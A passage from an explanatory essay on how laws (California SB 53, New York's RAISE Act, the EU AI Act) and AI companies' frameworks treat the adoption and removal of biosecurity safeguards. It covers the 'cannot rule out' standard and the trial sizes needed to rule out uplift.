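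The state and European laws mostly require developers to assess dangers and explain their precautions, but let developers choose the safeguards. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires a large developer that significantly changes its published safety framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company can therefore still loosen a safeguard under the law, but doing so without explanation is risky.

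New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, and they removed the ban. Industry pressure and the wish for consistent state rules explain the change better than any new assessment of the danger. Also in December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Anthropic's system card from September 2026 still lists California's law among those that apply to the company.

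The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's limit. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, which under the accompanying code of practice include biological weapons. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. If the Commission has itself designated the model, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new, detailed and objective reasons. The Act has the clearest procedure of any rule in the table for responding to a lower assessment, although it puts the burden of proof on the company.

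### When a company "cannot rule out" a danger

Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted their 2025 safeguards because they couldn't show that a model was harmless. OpenAI used the same test for hacking in 2026, when it announced that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities" in a new model. This test is sensible for a danger that could kill many people, because waiting for proof might mean waiting for an attack. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by a member of the Active Site team, likewise advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial finds an urgent need for them.

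In principle, a company that applies safeguards whenever it is less than 95 percent sure that a model is harmless can remove them once it is more than 95 percent sure. But that certainty is harder to reach with a strong model. A weak model fails a cheap written test, which is enough to rule out the danger. A strong model passes, but passing doesn't prove that it would help anyone in a laboratory, so the company needs an expensive trial to become sure again.

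Active Site's trial gives an idea of how many participants it would take to rule out a large effect from AI. Suppose that AI makes no difference and that 6.6 percent of people succeed with or without it. To have an 80 percent chance of ruling out even a doubling of the success rate, researchers would need about 460 people in each group, six times as many as Active Site recruited. Ruling out a 50 percent increase would take about 1,350 in each group.

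The slowness of trials is a further obstacle. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last laboratory session, but Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 ten weeks after Mythos 5.1. A trial that cleared one model would usually report after the company had replaced it. NIH did not have this problem when it wanted to know whether recombinant bacteria could infect mice, because the organism stayed the same while scientists studied it.

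A trial that found no uplift from a strong model would also clear weaker ones, so companies could lift safeguards on older models even if testing never caught up with the newest. It would also help if companies stated in advance how much uplift they would accept, such as a 50 percent increase in novices' success, because researchers would then know how large a trial to run. The "cannot rule out" standard sets no such threshold, and no trial can prove that uplift is exactly zero.

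Uncertainty does not always lead to more caution. In 2025, Anthropic was unsure whether Opus 4 had crossed a threshold and acted as if it had. In 2026, it was unsure whether its models had crossed the CB-2 threshold and concluded that they had not. Gentic.news argues that this approach is biased towards "not crossed" when tests are inadequate, although it notes that Anthropic introduced protections against both kinds of weapon for Mythos 5. The burden of proof thus favours keeping existing safeguards, but it can also favour postponing new ones.

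A company can still release a model that crosses a threshold. OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as both its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity and the most capable model it has broadly released. A company that admits it can't rule out a danger therefore has to add safeguards, which is a much smaller burden than cancelling a product.

The companies' frameworks say little about how safeguards should end. OpenAI's 2025 version says that if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection, "we may adjust our requirements." OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed and to announce the adjustment publicly. Anthropic's policy in force when the company activated ASL-3 had a similar clause, under which the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival had already created the danger. Google DeepMind's framework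 also made its commitments depend partly on what other developers do.

These clauses, which concern competition, would let a company relax its safeguards while the overall threat was rising, on the ground that its own model added little to that threat. None of the three frameworks sets a level of uplift at which a company should remove its biology safeguards, or a date by which it must decide whether a precautionary measure is still necessary. Nor do they explain what should happen if the danger falls for a reason unrelated to the model, for example because every DNA supplier has begun to screen its orders.
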